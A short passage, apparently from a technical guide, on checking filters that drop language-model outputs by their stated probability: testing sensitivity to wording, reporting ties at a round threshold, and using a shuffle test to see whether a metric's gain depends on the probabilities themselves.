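Stated probabilities change with wording, so the developer can reword the scoring question, score the same outputs again and compare which ones the filter rejects. The developer can also reword the outputs, since two descriptions of the same concept should get similar scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. The prompt for generating outputs may matter too. Far fewer packaging ideas had a probability of 0.10 or more when the prompt asked for ideas below that threshold. Scoring one set of ideas under both prompts would show whether the prompt changes the scores even when the ideas stay the same.

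**Many outputs are tied at the threshold.** If 300 of 1,000 outputs have a stated probability of exactly 0.10, a filter that discards outputs "above 0.10" keeps all 300, while one that discards outputs "at or above 0.10" removes them. Lingo and Chhajer use the first rule in their description of the filter and the second in their algorithm. Models often state round numbers, so ties are especially likely at a round threshold. The developer should report how many outputs lie exactly on the threshold.

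A filter may improve only the metrics that include the stated probabilities. A simple check is to shuffle the probabilities among the outputs, filter on the shuffled values and recalculate the metric with them. If the metric improves about as much as before, the improvement doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognise obvious outputs. The published pipeline's diversity score could have this problem because it includes the stated probability.
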